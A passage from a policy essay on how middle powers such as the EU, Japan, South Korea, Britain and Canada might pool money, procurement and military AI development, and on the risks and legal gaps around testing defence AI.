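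The most ambitious plans for cooperation are still proposals. Before the October summit, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to draw up a Middle Power Charter. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) compares it to the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Roosevelt and Churchill set out principles for the world after the war. A charter could commit its members to common safety standards, which sharing a supercomputer does not do by itself.

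### Pooling money and purchases

Brookings proposes a more practical alliance, beginning with Europe, Japan and South Korea. The members would share the parts of AI that need scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing. Each country would keep control of how it used the results. The first joint project could build on Noetra's work on AI for machines.

Brookings estimates that such an effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. It therefore emphasizes government purchasing more. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and building work a year. Committing 1% of that to jointly developed systems would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Suppliers could borrow against these orders, as Airbus did with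 its first aircraft orders.

A common market would also change what members compete for. Japanese and Korean companies could bid for European contracts, and European companies could bid for Japanese and Korean ones, so a government would have less reason to keep a weak national company in business. Members would get access to shared equipment and patents in proportion to what they contributed, and no single country could block a major decision.

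European joint projects have both succeeded and failed. Airbus had its own capital, a product to deliver and customers who had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European project to build a shared cloud and data infrastructure, had a standards association and little money, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. A middle-power alliance would face other problems too, including trade rules that limit discrimination against foreign suppliers and distrust between Japan and South Korea over sharing technology.

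The United States could also object. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine whether officials would send it. Its immediate target was a new Chinese organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover an alliance of middle powers. American pressure would work best in the Chokepoint World that Winter-Levy and his colleagues describe, where Washington can ration the best models.

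Pooling could make a race safer or more dangerous. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams mean a lower risk of disaster, so five countries working together should be safer than five working separately. But if the five could reach the frontier only by working together, their alliance would add a competitor where the danger is greatest. Brookings largely avoids this problem by concentrating on industrial uses. It would be more serious for Leicht's proposal that allied democracies build frontier models together.

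### Military AI

Defence is another reason for middle powers to spend more on AI. In the Chatham House report *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) argues that this spending could help create an AI market with more than two centres. Governments that no longer trust other countries to supply critical technology may prefer to buy from their own companies or close allies. In Lee and Malerba's terms, this could be a demand window, because a new kind of customer cares about more than price and quality. This preference may also leave each country with a small supplier that sells only to its own armed forces.

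In *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), published by the London defence institute RUSI, guest authors McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern make the most direct call for speed. They argue that countries such as Britain and Canada cannot win the race to build ever larger models, but can win the race to use AI widely in their economies and armed forces. They think a model close to the best is good enough for most purposes, although an advantage of milliseconds may matter in some military situations.

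Under one proposal, Britain and Canada would fund a joint accelerator for military AI, buy equipment together and let specialists work freely in either country. Canada has the money to try this. Its 2025 federal budget set aside nearly £43.4 billion for defence over five years, though only part of that will go to AI. Canada is also the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, the EU's programme for joint defence purchases.

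This is a race against potential enemies more than against other middle powers. Britain and Canada are allies, so Britain gains if Canadian forces have better systems. A joint purchasing programme would also reduce the pressure on each to rush its own supplier's product into service. The proposal does not deal with middle powers that are not allies, which would have less reason to hold back.

It is hard to tell whether military urgency weakens testing. The RUSI paper calls for the accelerator to produce systems that forces can use, rather than "open-ended studies and workshops", and this could squeeze out slower research into how the systems fail. But it also calls for more testing than is usual before deployment. AI would be tested at shared sites under realistic military conditions, and the results would influence which systems the two countries bought. Armed forces have their own reason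 to test carefully, since a faulty system can endanger the people using it, but that reason may count for less when commanders expect a war soon.

These proposals do not show how defence ministries test AI now. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their study because the rules are often unpublished, so they could not tell whether a rule was secret or did not exist. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, and South Korea's act exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security. A defence ministry that wanted to move faster could therefore shorten its tests without breaking either law or having to tell the public.
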